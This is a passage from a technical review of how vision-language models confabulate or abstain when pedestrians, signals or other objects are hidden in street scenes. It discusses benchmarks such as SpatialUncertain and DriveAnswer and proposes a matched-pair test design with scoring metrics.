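PKL(V) = Σ D_KL [p(x | all road users) ‖ p(x | V)]

where p(x | ...) is the planner's probability distribution over the car's future positions and the sum runs over moments in the next few seconds. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The importance of a hidden road user *h* is the amount by which revealing it would reduce the divergence:

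gain(h) = PKL(V) − PKL(V with h added)

Chahe and colleagues trained on the 1,000 nuScenes scenes with the highest divergence and tested on 250 others. Each scene had three sets of images from six cameras, with one second between sets. GPT-5 wrote the reference answers after the researchers told it what the hidden road user was and where it was. The researchers checked a subset by hand.

Without training on these scenes, the best of 18 models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, averaged 44.0% accuracy over seven multiple-choice fields. After training, InternVL3.5-14B had the best average, 59.4%. The table shows how training changed that model's results.

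| What the model had to identify | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Type of hidden road user | 32.8% | 74.0% |
| Camera showing the evidence | 16.8% | 46.8% |
| Kind of visual cue | 64.8% | 79.6% |
| Kind of occlusion | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Type of occluder | 39.2% | 46.4% |
| Priority (high, medium or low) | 18.4% | 55.6% |
| Direction from the car | 20.8% | 49.6% |

Some of this improvement reflects better default answers. Chahe and colleagues don't report a score for a model that always chooses the same label, but it can be worked out from their results. On priority, several models have an accuracy of 0.548 and an F1 score, which also accounts for how errors fall across labels, of 0.388. A model would get exactly these scores if it gave every scene the same label and that label was right for 54.8% of them. The same reasoning gives a constant-answer accuracy of 71.2% for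 the kind of visual cue. The trained InternVL3.5-14B beat the constant answer by less than one percentage point on priority and by about eight on the cue, although its F1 score on priority shows that it did vary its answers.

The lowest scores before training probably had little to do with perception either. InternVL3.5-1B made the largest gain in the study, from an average of 9.2% to 54.5%. But before training it scored exactly zero on six of the seven fields, where even random guesses would sometimes have been right, so it probably failed to produce the required format.

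Training on these scenes worked better than training on randomly chosen hidden road users. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, averaged 54.3% accuracy, compared with 40.5%. Chahe and colleagues conclude that models learn more from hidden road users that affect the plan. They may be right, but they chose the test scenes in the same way as the better training set, and training data that resembles the test usually helps.

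For hidden pedestrians, the larger gap is that every scene in the benchmark contains a hidden road user. A model that always reported one would not be penalized, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model calls occupied space empty, or empty space occupied. The reference answers also include GPT-5's guesses about what the hidden road user is about to do, such as pull out from a gate. A model that matches these answers has learned to guess what GPT-5 would guess, which could be useful to a planner if the output labels the guesses as such.

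The trained models also took 47 to 323 milliseconds to produce each answer, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 0.4 to 2.7 m. Chahe and colleagues suggest running such a model two to five times a second alongside the main perception system. At twice a second, the car moves about 4 m between answers, so the child in the worked example could come into view and be level with the camera before the next answer.

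### Half-hidden pedestrians and intent

The system that Pu and colleagues tested predicts whether a pedestrian will yield to the car. When the car is at a junction and within 15 m of a pedestrian, Qwen3-VL-8B describes the camera image in words. A language model, GPT-OSS 20B, then makes the prediction from this description, a record of the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and six worked examples. If it predicts that the pedestrian will yield, the car carries on as before. Otherwise, the car brakes, and brakes earlier for children and older people.

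Pu and colleagues ran most of their tests in CARLA, but they also used 24 real scenes from dashboard-camera recordings made in Toronto. The system was right in 17 of the 18 scenes where no more than 15% of the pedestrian's body was hidden, and in 4 of the 6 where more was hidden. They call occlusion the dominant factor in real-world performance, and point out that in the six harder scenes, vehicles, street furniture or plants covered parts of the body that help reveal intent, such as the lower body and feet.

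Six scenes are too few to support that conclusion. The system made three errors across the 24 scenes, and if these had fallen at random, at least two would have landed among the six about one time in seven. The comparison also covers the whole system, which received motion data as well as an image, so it is weak evidence of how well a VLM would do with the photograph alone.

The simulated scenes give some idea of how much movement matters. In 14 of them, the pedestrians behaved ambiguously, for instance by starting to cross and then turning back. A version of the system that used only the image was right in 7, no better than chance. A version that used only motion was right in 8, and the full system in 10. In another set of simulations, some of the pedestrians the system misjudged stood still and then began to cross within 0.3 seconds. An image taken just before they moved may contain no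 evidence that they were about to cross, even with the whole body in view, just as it may contain no evidence of a hidden lamp's colour.

The language model also had to choose between "yielding" and "non-yielding", with no option for cases where the evidence left the pedestrian's intent unclear. The system had a cautious fallback for ambiguous or invalid outputs, but a confident guess would not trigger it. The system wrongly predicted yielding, the more dangerous error, for 2 of the 12 people in the Toronto scenes who did not yield.

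At 30 km/h the car needs about 13 m to stop, so the 15 m trigger would give the two models roughly 0.2 seconds to answer before the car could no longer stop in time, unless the 1-second reaction time already includes their processing. The system also starts only after it detects a pedestrian, so it offers no protection to one who is still behind the van.

### What dense streets add

A single van on an empty road can create an occlusion trap. Busy streets have several other features that could make a trap more likely or harder to avoid, but researchers have measured the effects of only some of them, mostly in other settings.

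| Feature | Possible effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More occluders | More places where someone could stand unseen | Certain as geometry; effect on VLM answers not measured |
| Smaller visible fragments | Less evidence about each person or signal | Measured in related tasks |
| Strong regularities | A firmer expectation about what is hidden | Measured for other objects; conjectured for pedestrians |
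| Many objects at once | Competition for the model's attention | Conjectured |
| Crowds | People and signals hidden together | Conjectured |

A row of ten parked vehicles has ten front corners like the one in the worked example. If a model had an independent 2% chance of missing something important at each corner, its chance of at least one miss would be about 18%, and higher for a longer row. The real chances are unknown and wouldn't be independent, since a model that fails to recognize that one parked car could be hiding something will probably make the same mistake with the next.

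The evidence on visible fragments is better. Both Noe and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found that models do worse on road signs and other objects when less of the object is visible, and that distance adds to the problem. None of these studies varied how much of a pedestrian was visible.

Streets are also predictable. Parked cars usually stay parked, pavements carry pedestrians and most people cross at crossings. Surroundings influenced the answers in tests by Vo and colleagues and by Lan and colleagues, so an ordinary-looking street plausibly makes a model more likely to answer "clear". Nobody appears to have tested this with people hidden behind parked cars.

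#### Counting behind a box

The best evidence on scenes with many objects comes from Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *CAPTURE*, who had models count objects that a black box partly covered. They used 924 photographs of things in regular patterns, such as cans in a grid, and 1,250 simple drawings of dots or squares. The instructions told the models to assume that the pattern continued behind the box. They measured error as

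100 × |true count − answer| / (true count + answer)

averaged over the images. Answering 8 when the true count is 6 gives an error of about 14%. A reply that contained no single number scored 100%, the worst possible result, so abstaining could never pay.

The box raised the average error of four models (GPT-4o, InternVL2, Molmo and Qwen2-VL) from 21.1% to 27.4% on photographs and from 9.3% to 14.2% on drawings. GPT-4o did best, with an error of 14.8% on the covered photographs. Three students who tried 100 examples from each set had errors of 3.8% on the photographs and 0.9% on the drawings. All four models are old, and newer ones may count much better.

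In the drawings, error rose with the number of hidden objects and depended much less on the total. If the same held for streets, the number of hidden objects would matter more than the total number, which counts slightly against the idea that objects compete for attention. But the drawings contained at most 15 identical shapes on a plain background. A street may contain dozens of different objects, and a model has to find the relevant ones before it can reason about them.

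Pothiraj and colleagues also found signs that the models are biased towards particular numbers. GPT-4o gave 8, 9, 10 and 12 too often, while InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL favoured 5 and 10. These are round numbers or common group sizes. A model asked how many people are waiting behind a bus might also give a familiar number, although the study did not involve people.

Much of the error was unrelated to the box. When the researchers gave three of the models the coordinates of the visible objects as text, average error on the covered photographs fell from 25.7% to 17.3%, below the 19.5% the same models had scored with no box. Filling in the covered area with an image generator reduced the error only to 23.2% and made GPT-4o slightly worse.

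Even perfect performance on this test would be of limited use in a crowd. The arrangement of cans in a grid limits how many more there can be, but people at a bus stop can stand anywhere. Pothiraj and colleagues make this point with a random pile of coins, where it is hard to tell whether an object covering part of the pile hides more coins. For a crowd, a model can give a supported lower limit, such as "at least six people are visible", and add that a bus hides the rest of the pavement.

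#### When the crowd is the occluder

Unlike a parked van, a crowd moves, so gaps open and close, and a second photograph may show what the first did not. The people in a crowd also overlap. *Beyond What Meets the Eye* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) collects 904 photographs in which appearances mislead, and one of the causes it identifies is an unclear boundary that makes two objects look like one. A model could leave a child out of its description for this reason if the child is partly behind an adult in similar clothes.

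A crowd can hide a signal and also suggest what it shows, whereas the van in the original photograph only hides the lamps. If a group of people steps off the kerb in front of a phone held at chest height, their heads may cover the lamps while their movement suggests the answer "walk". Someone relying on the phone could then follow a crowd that is crossing on red. This is conjecture, because none of the studies here varied crowd density.

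### Whether expectations carry between cities

The chance that a gap between parked cars hides a pedestrian depends on local habits. A guess of "nobody there" is more likely to be wrong where people routinely cross between stopped vehicles than where nearly everyone walks to a crossing. A model that learned what to expect in one city could therefore be overconfident in another. Pu and colleagues cite earlier research in which programs that predict crossing from movement did 25% to 40% worse when moved to a different region. Those programs were not VLMs, but their task is similar to judging whether a half-hidden pedestrian intends to cross.

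*Robusto-2* (Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues, 2026) compared answers about driving scenes in Lima and New York. Ten drivers from Lima, ten from New York and ten VLMs answered 20 questions about each of 20 five-second dashcam clips, ten from each city. Some questions were factual, and others asked for ratings of danger or judgements such as whether pedestrians could safely cross. The pattern of answers was much the same for the two cities. Another language model judged how closely pairs of answers agreed, and the differences between Lima and New York were not statistically significant for any of the three groups of questions it judged.

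This is weaker evidence of transfer than it may seem, because the study measured whether people and models agreed and deliberately did not score answers as right or wrong. Two models that both overlooked a hidden pedestrian would count as agreeing. The numerical ratings differed between the cities for most combinations of model and question, but the clips showed different events, so the researchers could not attribute the differences to the cities.

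The choice of clips is also a problem. Cespedes and colleagues wanted unusual scenes, so they started with 200 clips and kept those on which VLMs disagreed most. But an occlusion trap depends on a scene that looks ordinary. If models share a strong expectation about such a scene, they will tend to give the same answer, and the selection would have removed that clip. The main comparison also did not separate scenes with hidden road users from scenes without them.

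MSIBench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from their photographs, does test misleading expectations. One of the five causes of error it distinguishes is "experience-driven bias", where a learned expectation leads to a wrong interpretation. Its images include streets and car parks. The commercial models averaged 62.6% on true-or-false questions about all the scenes, where guessing would give 50%, and 44.7% when they had to plan actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 80.7% and 63.6% on the same tasks. More reasoning had small and inconsistent effects.

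These scores show that recent models can misread a scene even when the evidence is in view. Neither benchmark shows whether a model's expectations about hidden pedestrians hold in a city unlike those in its training data. MSIBench sorts its outdoor images into urban and natural scenes but does not compare cities. Its photographs also come mostly from online collections of striking illusions, whereas a scene with a child hidden behind a parked van is dangerous partly because it looks ordinary.

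## Building a test

No published benchmark appears to test models on signals and doors the way the matched videos of Pramono and colleagues test them on simulated collisions. Existing tests contain most of the parts such a benchmark would need. The steps below are in the order a researcher would take them, with the pedestrian signal behind the van as the example.

### The object, its state and the permitted answers

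A suitable object has a few visibly different states and surroundings that suggest one of them. A pedestrian signal meets both conditions, but a door lock fails the first. Even an unobstructed photograph rarely shows whether a door is locked, so there would be no answerable version to compare with one where the lock is hidden.

The researcher then decides which answers to allow. *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (2026), which presents a set of labelled junction images, records the signal's colour and whether the vehicle may proceed for each of four manoeuvres: left, straight, right and U-turn. The label is "none" where annotators could not reliably identify the relevant signal. This label is too coarse for an occlusion test, since "none" could mean that the signal is hidden or that the junction doesn't have one. For a pedestrian signal, a better set of answers would be "walk", "don't walk",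 "there is a signal but I can't see what it shows" and "there is no pedestrian signal".

Some test formats don't allow a model to abstain. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) required a yes or no answer to every driving question and excluded replies that could not be read as either from its accuracy figures. A reply such as "the van is in the way" would therefore have been excluded.

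In *VB* (Tripathi, 2026), a benchmark about what photographs show, a model marks a claim as visibly true or visibly false, or abstains. Where something limits the view, the model also gives the reason by picking a code such as "occlusion", "out of frame" or "lighting or distance". The code is useful because each problem has a different remedy. A user can step around a van that blocks the view but has to move closer to read a distant sign.

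VB's main score does not measure abstention on hidden states, though. Its questions are about whether something is visible, such as a key's blade, and if the blade is covered, the right answer is a definite no. All 300 scored items have definite answers like this. GPT-5 still abstained on 78 of them, and the benchmark's main accuracy measure gave it 0.25 points each time, compared with up to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A signal test needs questions about both whether the lamps are visible, which always has an answer, and what they show, which may not.

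### Where the true state comes from

A confabulation can happen to be correct, so the researcher can score an answer about a hidden signal without knowing which lamp was lit. The true state is still useful because it shows how often the model's guesses would have misled someone and lets the researcher check that the picture doesn't reveal the signal's state.

| Source of the true state | Realism | Editing artefacts | Cost | Main weakness |
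|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Lowest | None, but everything looks rendered | High to set up, then very low per image | Results may not carry over to photographs |
| Second camera | Highest | None | High, with two synchronised cameras at every site | Few scenes |
| Earlier or later frames | High | None | Low if recordings exist | The state may change between frames |
| Masking a visible object | Fairly high, apart from the mask | Likely | Lowest | The model may react to the edit |

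With a simulator, unlike the other methods, a researcher can render the same scene twice with the lamps hidden, once with "walk" lit and once with "don't walk" lit, and compare the two images pixel by pixel. If the images are identical, no model could tell the states apart. Any difference, such as a faint green glow on a wet road, means the image leaks information about the signal.

Driving recordings are an easy source of facts about hidden objects, and Chahe and colleagues used the labels in one such collection to find road users that the car could not see. The state of a hidden signal is harder to establish because it changes. In the example junction, where "walk" is lit for 14 seconds of a 90-second cycle, the display changes twice per cycle, so a frame taken two seconds later has about a 4% chance of showing a different state. The researcher can remove this error by using only recordings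 in which the lamps are visible before and after the van blocks them and show the same state both times. The lamps must also be out of sight for less than 14 seconds, so that the signal does not have time to change and change back.

Masking starts from a photograph in which the lamps are visible. Noe and colleagues used an opaque rectangle to stand in for a vehicle, tree or pedestrian in front of a road sign. A rectangle is easy to place but looks nothing like a van. A van pasted in by an image generator may have odd edges or shadows. Tripathi avoided both problems by changing the real scene, for example by moving the obstruction and retaking the photograph. He kept the camera and lighting fixed unless the question was about them. This takes time, and VB has only 100 groups of items.

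### Matched pairs

Each image of a hidden signal needs a partner image in which the lamps are visible and everything else is as similar as possible. Without the partner images, a model that always abstained would get a perfect score.

The closest published example in driving is DriveAnswer, which Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das built from nuScenes recordings (*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). For each of 20,151 questions, they listed the evidence needed to answer it, such as a view of a particular car or an earlier frame showing where it had been. Each question has two versions, one with all the listed evidence and one missing at least one item. They removed evidence by withholding whole frames or camera views, without editing any images.

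They tested five open models on 2,830 of these pairs. The best, Gemma-4-12B, answered correctly in 67.31% of cases with full evidence and abstained in 69.47% of cases without it, but it did both for only 44.35% of the pairs. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 54.81%, 49.26% and 17.42%. If Qwen's successes on the two versions had been unrelated, it would have done both for about 27% of the pairs. The lower figure, which separate averages would have hidden, means that it tended to abstain on the questions it could not answer even with full evidence.

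With the earlier frames, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 83.23% of the questions about whether a road user was moving. But it succeeded on both versions of only 1.08% of the pairs, and it almost always answered from views that Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das considered insufficient. Telling from one photograph whether a pedestrian is waiting or stepping out is a similar problem. Some of the model's answers may have been reasonable inferences, since a car in a marked bay is probably parked. The missing evidence was also a frame or view that the model never received, rather than something hidden within the image, such as a signal behind a van.

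### Measuring how much is hidden

In SpatialUncertain, their benchmark of rendered indoor scenes, Zhang and colleagues measure occlusion by rendering each view twice, once with the occluder and once without it. The visibility ratio is

r = |M_occ(T)| / |M_ref(T)|

where T is the target object, |M_occ(T)| is the number of its pixels that are visible with the occluder in place, and |M_ref(T)| is the number visible when only that occluder is removed. A ratio of 1 means that the occluder hides none of the target. Their 5% boundary between partial and full occlusion is a ratio of 0.05, below which people can usually no longer identify the object.

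The formula accounts only for what the chosen occluder hides. Suppose an unobstructed signal would fill 1,200 pixels, but a tree covers 900 of them and the van covers 100 of the remaining 300. The ratio is 200/300, or 0.67, although only 17% of the signal is visible. In a crowded street, the reference image should therefore leave out everything in front of the signal.

A test of state needs a second ratio for the part that shows the state. If the van leaves 480 of the signal's 1,200 pixels visible but covers all 150 pixels of the lamps, the ratio is 0.4 for the signal and 0 for the lamps. The researcher could move the van in steps so that the lamp ratio falls from 1 through 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 to 0. This would show where the model stops reading the lamps and whether it starts to abstain there. The number of visible lamp pixels also matters, because 20% of a lamp may be legible up close but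 not at a distance.

### SpatialUncertain as a model design

SpatialUncertain is a good model for a signal test because it controls nearly everything except the view. Zhang and colleagues generated 240 indoor scenes of 43 room types. In each scene, they chose up to three clearly visible objects, each the only one of its kind, so that a question about "the bookshelf" could refer to only one thing. They then placed another object between the camera and the chosen one, without letting it overlap walls or furniture.

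This produced 618 partly occluded views and 434 fully occluded ones, along with clear views for comparison. The questions cover whether the target is visible, where it is relative to another object, which of two objects is nearer and which is larger. The correct answers come from the geometry of the scene. Seven reviewers removed about a third of the candidates because the rendering was faulty or a partly occluded view left the answer unclear. "Cannot determine" is the correct answer to 22% of the 5,928 questions on occlusion.

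The table gives results for eight models. Zhang and colleagues report the first two columns, and the last is an estimate calculated from their figures for how many of each model's abstentions were correct.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% | 1% |
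| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% | 42.0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0% | 45.5% | 13% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9% | 8.3% | 2% |

All eight models abstained more often when the target was hidden, so they responded to the missing evidence, but far too weakly. Zhang and colleagues argue that models often get better at abstaining by becoming more cautious about everything. GPT-4o fits this pattern, but Gemini 3.0 Flash came second in both of the first two columns, so a model can abstain more without giving up accuracy. The models also did well on the visibility questions. They could often report that an object was hidden and still answer a question about its position.

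Gemini 2.5 Flash may be worse at recognizing hidden targets than the table suggests. On a sample of 150 unanswerable questions about fully hidden targets, it abstained 56.0% of the time with the image and 49.3% without it, a difference that may be due to chance.

#### Prompting, fine-tuning and a second view

Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt that instructed the model to check its evidence before answering. GPT-5-mini's abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. With the benchmark's mix of questions, this lowers overall accuracy from about 53% to 49%. The prompt could still be worthwhile where a confabulation would have serious consequences. It may also have been stricter than necessary, since it called for abstention if the viewpoint could be misleading, even when nothing important was hidden.

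Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B worked much better. The training used LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. On separate test scenes, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 74.6% on answerable questions and from 69.3% to 94.7% on unanswerable ones. These scenes were evidently easier than the main set, where the model had abstained on only 42.0% of the unanswerable questions before fine-tuning. They also came from the same generator as the training scenes, so the gain may be smaller on photographs.

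The experiment with a second view tested perspective, not occlusion. The benchmark includes pairs of objects where the smaller one looks larger because it is nearer the camera. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 25% of these correctly from the misleading view and 51% when it also had a view taken at roughly equal distances from both objects. A depth map raised accuracy from 25% to only 33%. A second view ought to help even more with a hidden signal, since it could show lamps hidden in the first, but the study didn't test this.

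The model also has to detect that it needs the other view. When asked directly to choose the most informative of five views, GPT-5.4 did so 70.9% of the time. It succeeded 28.5% of the time when it had to either answer correctly from the misleading view or abstain and then choose a better one.

### A context-swap test

SpatialUncertain varies the view but not what the scene leads a viewer to expect. To test whether stopped cars lead a model to report "walk", a researcher has to vary the cars while keeping the signal hidden. The following design is a proposed way to do this, and nobody appears to have run it.

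Each of 200 pairs shows a different simulated crossing with a van covering the lamps. In one image, cars are driving over the crossing. In the other, they are waiting behind the line. The van, the pole top, the people at the kerb and the lighting stay the same. A still image can't show movement directly, so the position of the cars has to convey it, perhaps with slight motion blur. The hidden signal shows "don't walk" in both images, which is possible at a real junction even when cars are stopped. An answer of "walk" is therefore wrong as well as unsupported.

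The model sees each image in a separate conversation and says what the signal shows. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the answer follows the cars, from "don't walk" when they are moving to "walk" when they have stopped. Let *c* be the number in which it changes the other way. Some models vary their answers at random, and random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so the net effect of the cars is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of pairs. Its standard error is

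√[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n] / n

Suppose *b* is 70 and *c* is 10. The net effect is 60 out of 200, or 30%, with a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 38%. This is enough to show that the cars matter, but not to rank two models whose results are a few points apart. If no answer followed the cars in the 200 pairs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

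The calculation assumes 200 unrelated crossings. If the researcher instead made ten pairs from each of 20 crossings, results from the same crossing would tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the 200 pairs would provide about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 17% to 43%. Asking about the same pair repeatedly measures how consistent the model is, but it also adds little information about other crossings.

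#### What a changed answer means

Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish a confabulation from a labelled inference. Cars driving over the crossing are good evidence that the signal shows "don't walk", so a careful observer would also change their answer on seeing them. The test therefore has to check whether the model presents its conclusion as something it saw.

| Answer with moving cars | Answer with stopped cars | Follows the cars? | Kind of answer |
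|---|---|---|---|
| "It shows 'don't walk'." | "It shows 'walk'." | Yes | Confabulation |
| "The van hides it, but the traffic suggests 'don't walk'." | "The van hides it. The cars have stopped, so it may be 'walk'." | Yes | Labelled inference |
| "It shows 'walk'." | "It shows 'walk'." | No | Confabulation |
| "I can't see what it shows." | "I can't see what it shows." | No | Abstention |

A model that always answers "walk", as in the third row, is unaffected by the cars and would get a perfect score on a test that counted only changes, even though every one of its answers is a confabulation. The researcher therefore has to record both the signal state given in each reply and whether the reply states that the lamps are out of view. Asking the model directly whether it can see the lamps would help, but only in a separate conversation, because the question is a strong hint.

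The weather test of Gangisetty and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it counts any change of answer, right or wrong. They took 24 clear-weather driving scenes, made versions with fog, rain and snow, and counted how often six small open models changed their answers to questions such as whether to turn on the headlights. The models changed 29.2% of their answers on average, from 13.4% for Moondream 2B to 39.3% for PaliGemma 3B. Gangisetty and colleagues interpret a low rate as a sign that a model is not using the image, which is plausible for Moondream, since it also tended to answer "yes" whatever the scene. But a high rate doesn't show that a model is accurate, because some answers should stay the same in fog. PaliGemma changed its answers most often and was still less accurate across the weather questions (66.7%) than LLaVA-OneVision (78.3%).

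### Controls

Even a clear result from the context swap could have more than one cause. Three more versions of each scene would help tell the possible causes apart.

**No image.** Asking the question without an image shows the model's default answer, which may be a safe one. In examples from *DriveAction* (2025), a benchmark of driving decisions, GPT-4.1 generally chose to stop and wait at traffic lights when it had neither the image nor a description. A model that stops by default could appear careful about hidden signals without detecting that they are hidden. When Gangisetty and colleagues sent a blank image instead, the models often recommended a driving action with confidence, though they sometimes declined to answer. A blank image and a missing attachment are different inputs, so a study should report which it used.

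**A neutral mask** replaces the van with a plain grey shape that has exactly the same outline. It hides the same lamps, but the obstruction is obvious. If the model abstains for the grey shape and answers "walk" for the van, it is probably treating the van as ordinary scenery. The randomly placed black regions in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* are less suitable for this comparison because they could cover much more than one object.

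**An irrelevant occluder.** The van moves a few metres along the kerb, so that it covers a shopfront and leaves the lamps in view. The model should now read the signal. If it abstains, it has learned to be cautious whenever a van is present, regardless of what the van hides. Explanations need the same control. When Gangisetty and colleagues asked models to justify their answers, the models defended some wrong answers by citing blocked sightlines that did not exist. "A van is in the way" is good evidence of perception only if the model doesn't also give that reason when the view is clear.

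The researcher should also run the context swap with the lamps visible and showing "don't walk". A model that reports "walk" in this condition is overriding visible evidence.

### Wording the question

The question "What does the pedestrian signal show?" assumes that the signal is readable, but a yes-or-no version can be distorted by a model's tendency to say "yes". Gangisetty and colleagues found that Moondream 2B answered questions about junctions correctly 85.0% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 45.5% of the time when it was "no". If such a model agreed that a hidden signal showed "walk", it might be agreeing out of habit rather than inferring the signal from the stopped cars. Asking separately whether the signal shows "don't walk" would reveal this habit, because the model would agree with that too.

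Naming the opposite state is a more reliable way to reverse a question than adding the word "not". In the weather questions, the six models answered paraphrases consistently 78.5% to 87.1% of the time, but on negated questions only Qwen2.5-VL-7B was clearly better than chance, at 73.4%. Contradictory answers to a question and its negation might therefore reflect trouble with the word "not".

How strongly a prompt presses for an answer also affects how often models invent one. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built Ghost-100, a set of generated images in which the requested detail is missing or illegible, such as the name on a blurred badge. They tested three open models on 600 images at five levels of pressure. At the mildest level, they asked whether the name was clearly visible. At the next, they invited the model to try to transcribe it, and at the strongest they demanded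 it "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". Invented answers rose sharply between the first and second levels, but at higher levels the rate fell at least once for every model.

The first step changes the task as well as the tone, because "Transcribe the name", unlike "Is the name visible?", has no correct answer. The jump is still informative for a signal test because the same model may correctly report that it can't see the lamps and then name a colour when asked for one. A test that used only the first question would miss this failure.

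In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version with 800 images and nine open models and found very different responses to the same pressure.

| Model | Invented answers, mildest prompt | Invented answers, strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 38.62% | 63.75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.12% | 41.75% |
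| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.38% | 37.62% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.50% | 0.12% |

Gemma's rate peaked at 13.50% at the middle level, so a test with only the two extremes would have missed its worst result. InternVL2.5-8B stayed between 14.12% and 14.62% at every level.

This version added 200 images of scenes that strongly suggest an object which isn't there, such as a speaker at a podium without a microphone. These images come closest to an occlusion trap, because the surroundings create the expectation. But in the examples Jiang and colleagues give, the two strongest prompts told the model to answer "present" if it was uncertain. A model that did so was following instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how tone affects answers.

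A lower rate of invented answers under pressure can also mislead. In one example from Hong and colleagues, a model invented a name for an illegible badge when the prompts were weaker. Under the strongest prompt it withheld the name, but for privacy reasons, not because the badge was illegible. A signal test should count an abstention as correct only if the model gives the right reason, or at least doesn't give a wrong one.

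A neutral question that lists "cannot determine" among its answers is the fairest choice for the main results. The researcher can then repeat part of the test with an open question that doesn't mention abstention, and again with a fixed output format like those that driving software uses. Only the wording should change between these runs.

### Confirming what people can answer

The last step is to check the labels with people who haven't seen the unobstructed scene. For images with visible lamps, they should agree on the state. For images with hidden lamps, asking whether they can tell the state isn't enough, because people can overlook a reflection that a model might use.

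A forced guess is a stronger check. The researcher takes 200 scenes with stopped cars, sets half of the hidden signals to "walk" and half to "don't walk", and has reviewers guess each one. If the images contain no usable evidence, reviewers should be right about half the time, and a single reviewer's score should fall between 43% and 57% in 95% of cases. A score of 65% would mean that something in the images reveals the signal's state. A score near 50% is weaker evidence that the images contain no cue, because a model could pick up one that people miss. The pixel comparison therefore remains necessary wherever a simulator makes it possible.

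Reviewers will disagree about some partly covered lamps. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das removed cases that remained ambiguous after manual review, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the partial views that their reviewers could answer. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the half-visible lamps that a pedestrian would most want a warning about. Test builders could put those images in a separate set and record the share of reviewers who named each state instead of a single correct answer.

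## Scoring the answers

Suppose a test has 100 matched pairs of street scenes. The pedestrian signal's lamps are visible in one image of each pair, and a van hides them in the other. The signal shows "walk" in 80 pairs. Responses fall into six categories, shown here with invented results for one model. When the signal is hidden, this model either abstains or answers "walk".

| Lamps | Response | Category | Number |
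|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | The state shown | Supported and correct | 90 |
| Visible | The other state | Supported but wrong | 6 |
| Visible | "I can't tell" | False abstention | 4 |
| Hidden | "I can't tell" | Abstention | 30 |
| Hidden | The state that happens to be lit | Unsupported but right by luck | 56 |
| Hidden | The other state | Unsupported and wrong | 14 |

"Supported" means that the image contains the evidence needed to answer, so a supported but wrong answer is a misreading rather than a guess. Both unsupported categories are confabulations. An inference that is labelled as one, such as "the van hides it, but the stopped cars suggest 'walk'", needs a separate mark.

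Plain accuracy is the share of all responses that match the true state. For this model it is (90 + 56) / 200, or 73%. If the model stopped abstaining and answered "walk" to every hidden signal, 24 of the 30 extra answers would be right and its accuracy would rise to 85%, even though it would confabulate 100 times instead of 70. Accuracy on the visible signals alone is 90% in both cases and leaves out the confabulations.

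### Combining accuracy and abstention

The model abstained on 30 of the 100 hidden signals and 4 of the 100 visible ones, so its abstention recall is 30% and its false abstention rate is 4%. Pramono and colleagues combine them with accuracy on the answerable items in the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS):

PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − false abstention)

The invented model scores 0.90 × (0.30 − 0.04) = 0.234 out of 1. The difference in brackets is Youden's J, a statistic for rating diagnostic tests. It measures how much more often the model abstains when it should than when it shouldn't.

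A model scores zero on PECS when its abstention recall equals its false abstention rate, however accurate it is. Both rates are 0% for a model that always answers and 100% for one that always abstains, which also has zero accuracy. The two rates are also equal for a model that abstains at random. In TRAPSBench, the best PECS was 0.292 under the standard prompt and 0.568 when the prompt invited abstention.

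Subtracting false abstention can change a result considerably. With the invitation, Qwen3-VL-8B would have scored 0.328 on the false-premise questions if the score were just accuracy multiplied by abstention recall. Its PECS was 0.208 because it also abstained on 29.1% of the answerable questions.

Very different models can still get the same score. One with 60% accuracy, 43% abstention recall and 4% false abstention also scores 0.234, but it fails on four in ten visible signals. PECS also uses overall rates rather than results for each pair. The first invented model could have handled both images correctly in as few as 20 pairs or as many as 30. It is therefore also worth reporting the share of pairs with two correct responses, as Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das do for DriveAnswer.

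### Risk and coverage

Some systems attach a confidence value to each answer, and software can withhold answers below a chosen threshold. Coverage is the share of items that still get an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. The table gives three points on the curve for another invented model, tested on the same 200 images.

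| Confidence required | Answers, lamps visible | Answers, lamps hidden | Coverage | Risk, counting false answers | Risk, counting false or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 70 (1 wrong) | 5 (1 wrong) | 37.5% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| 0.80 | 90 (4 wrong) | 40 (8 wrong) | 65% | 9.2% | 33.8% |
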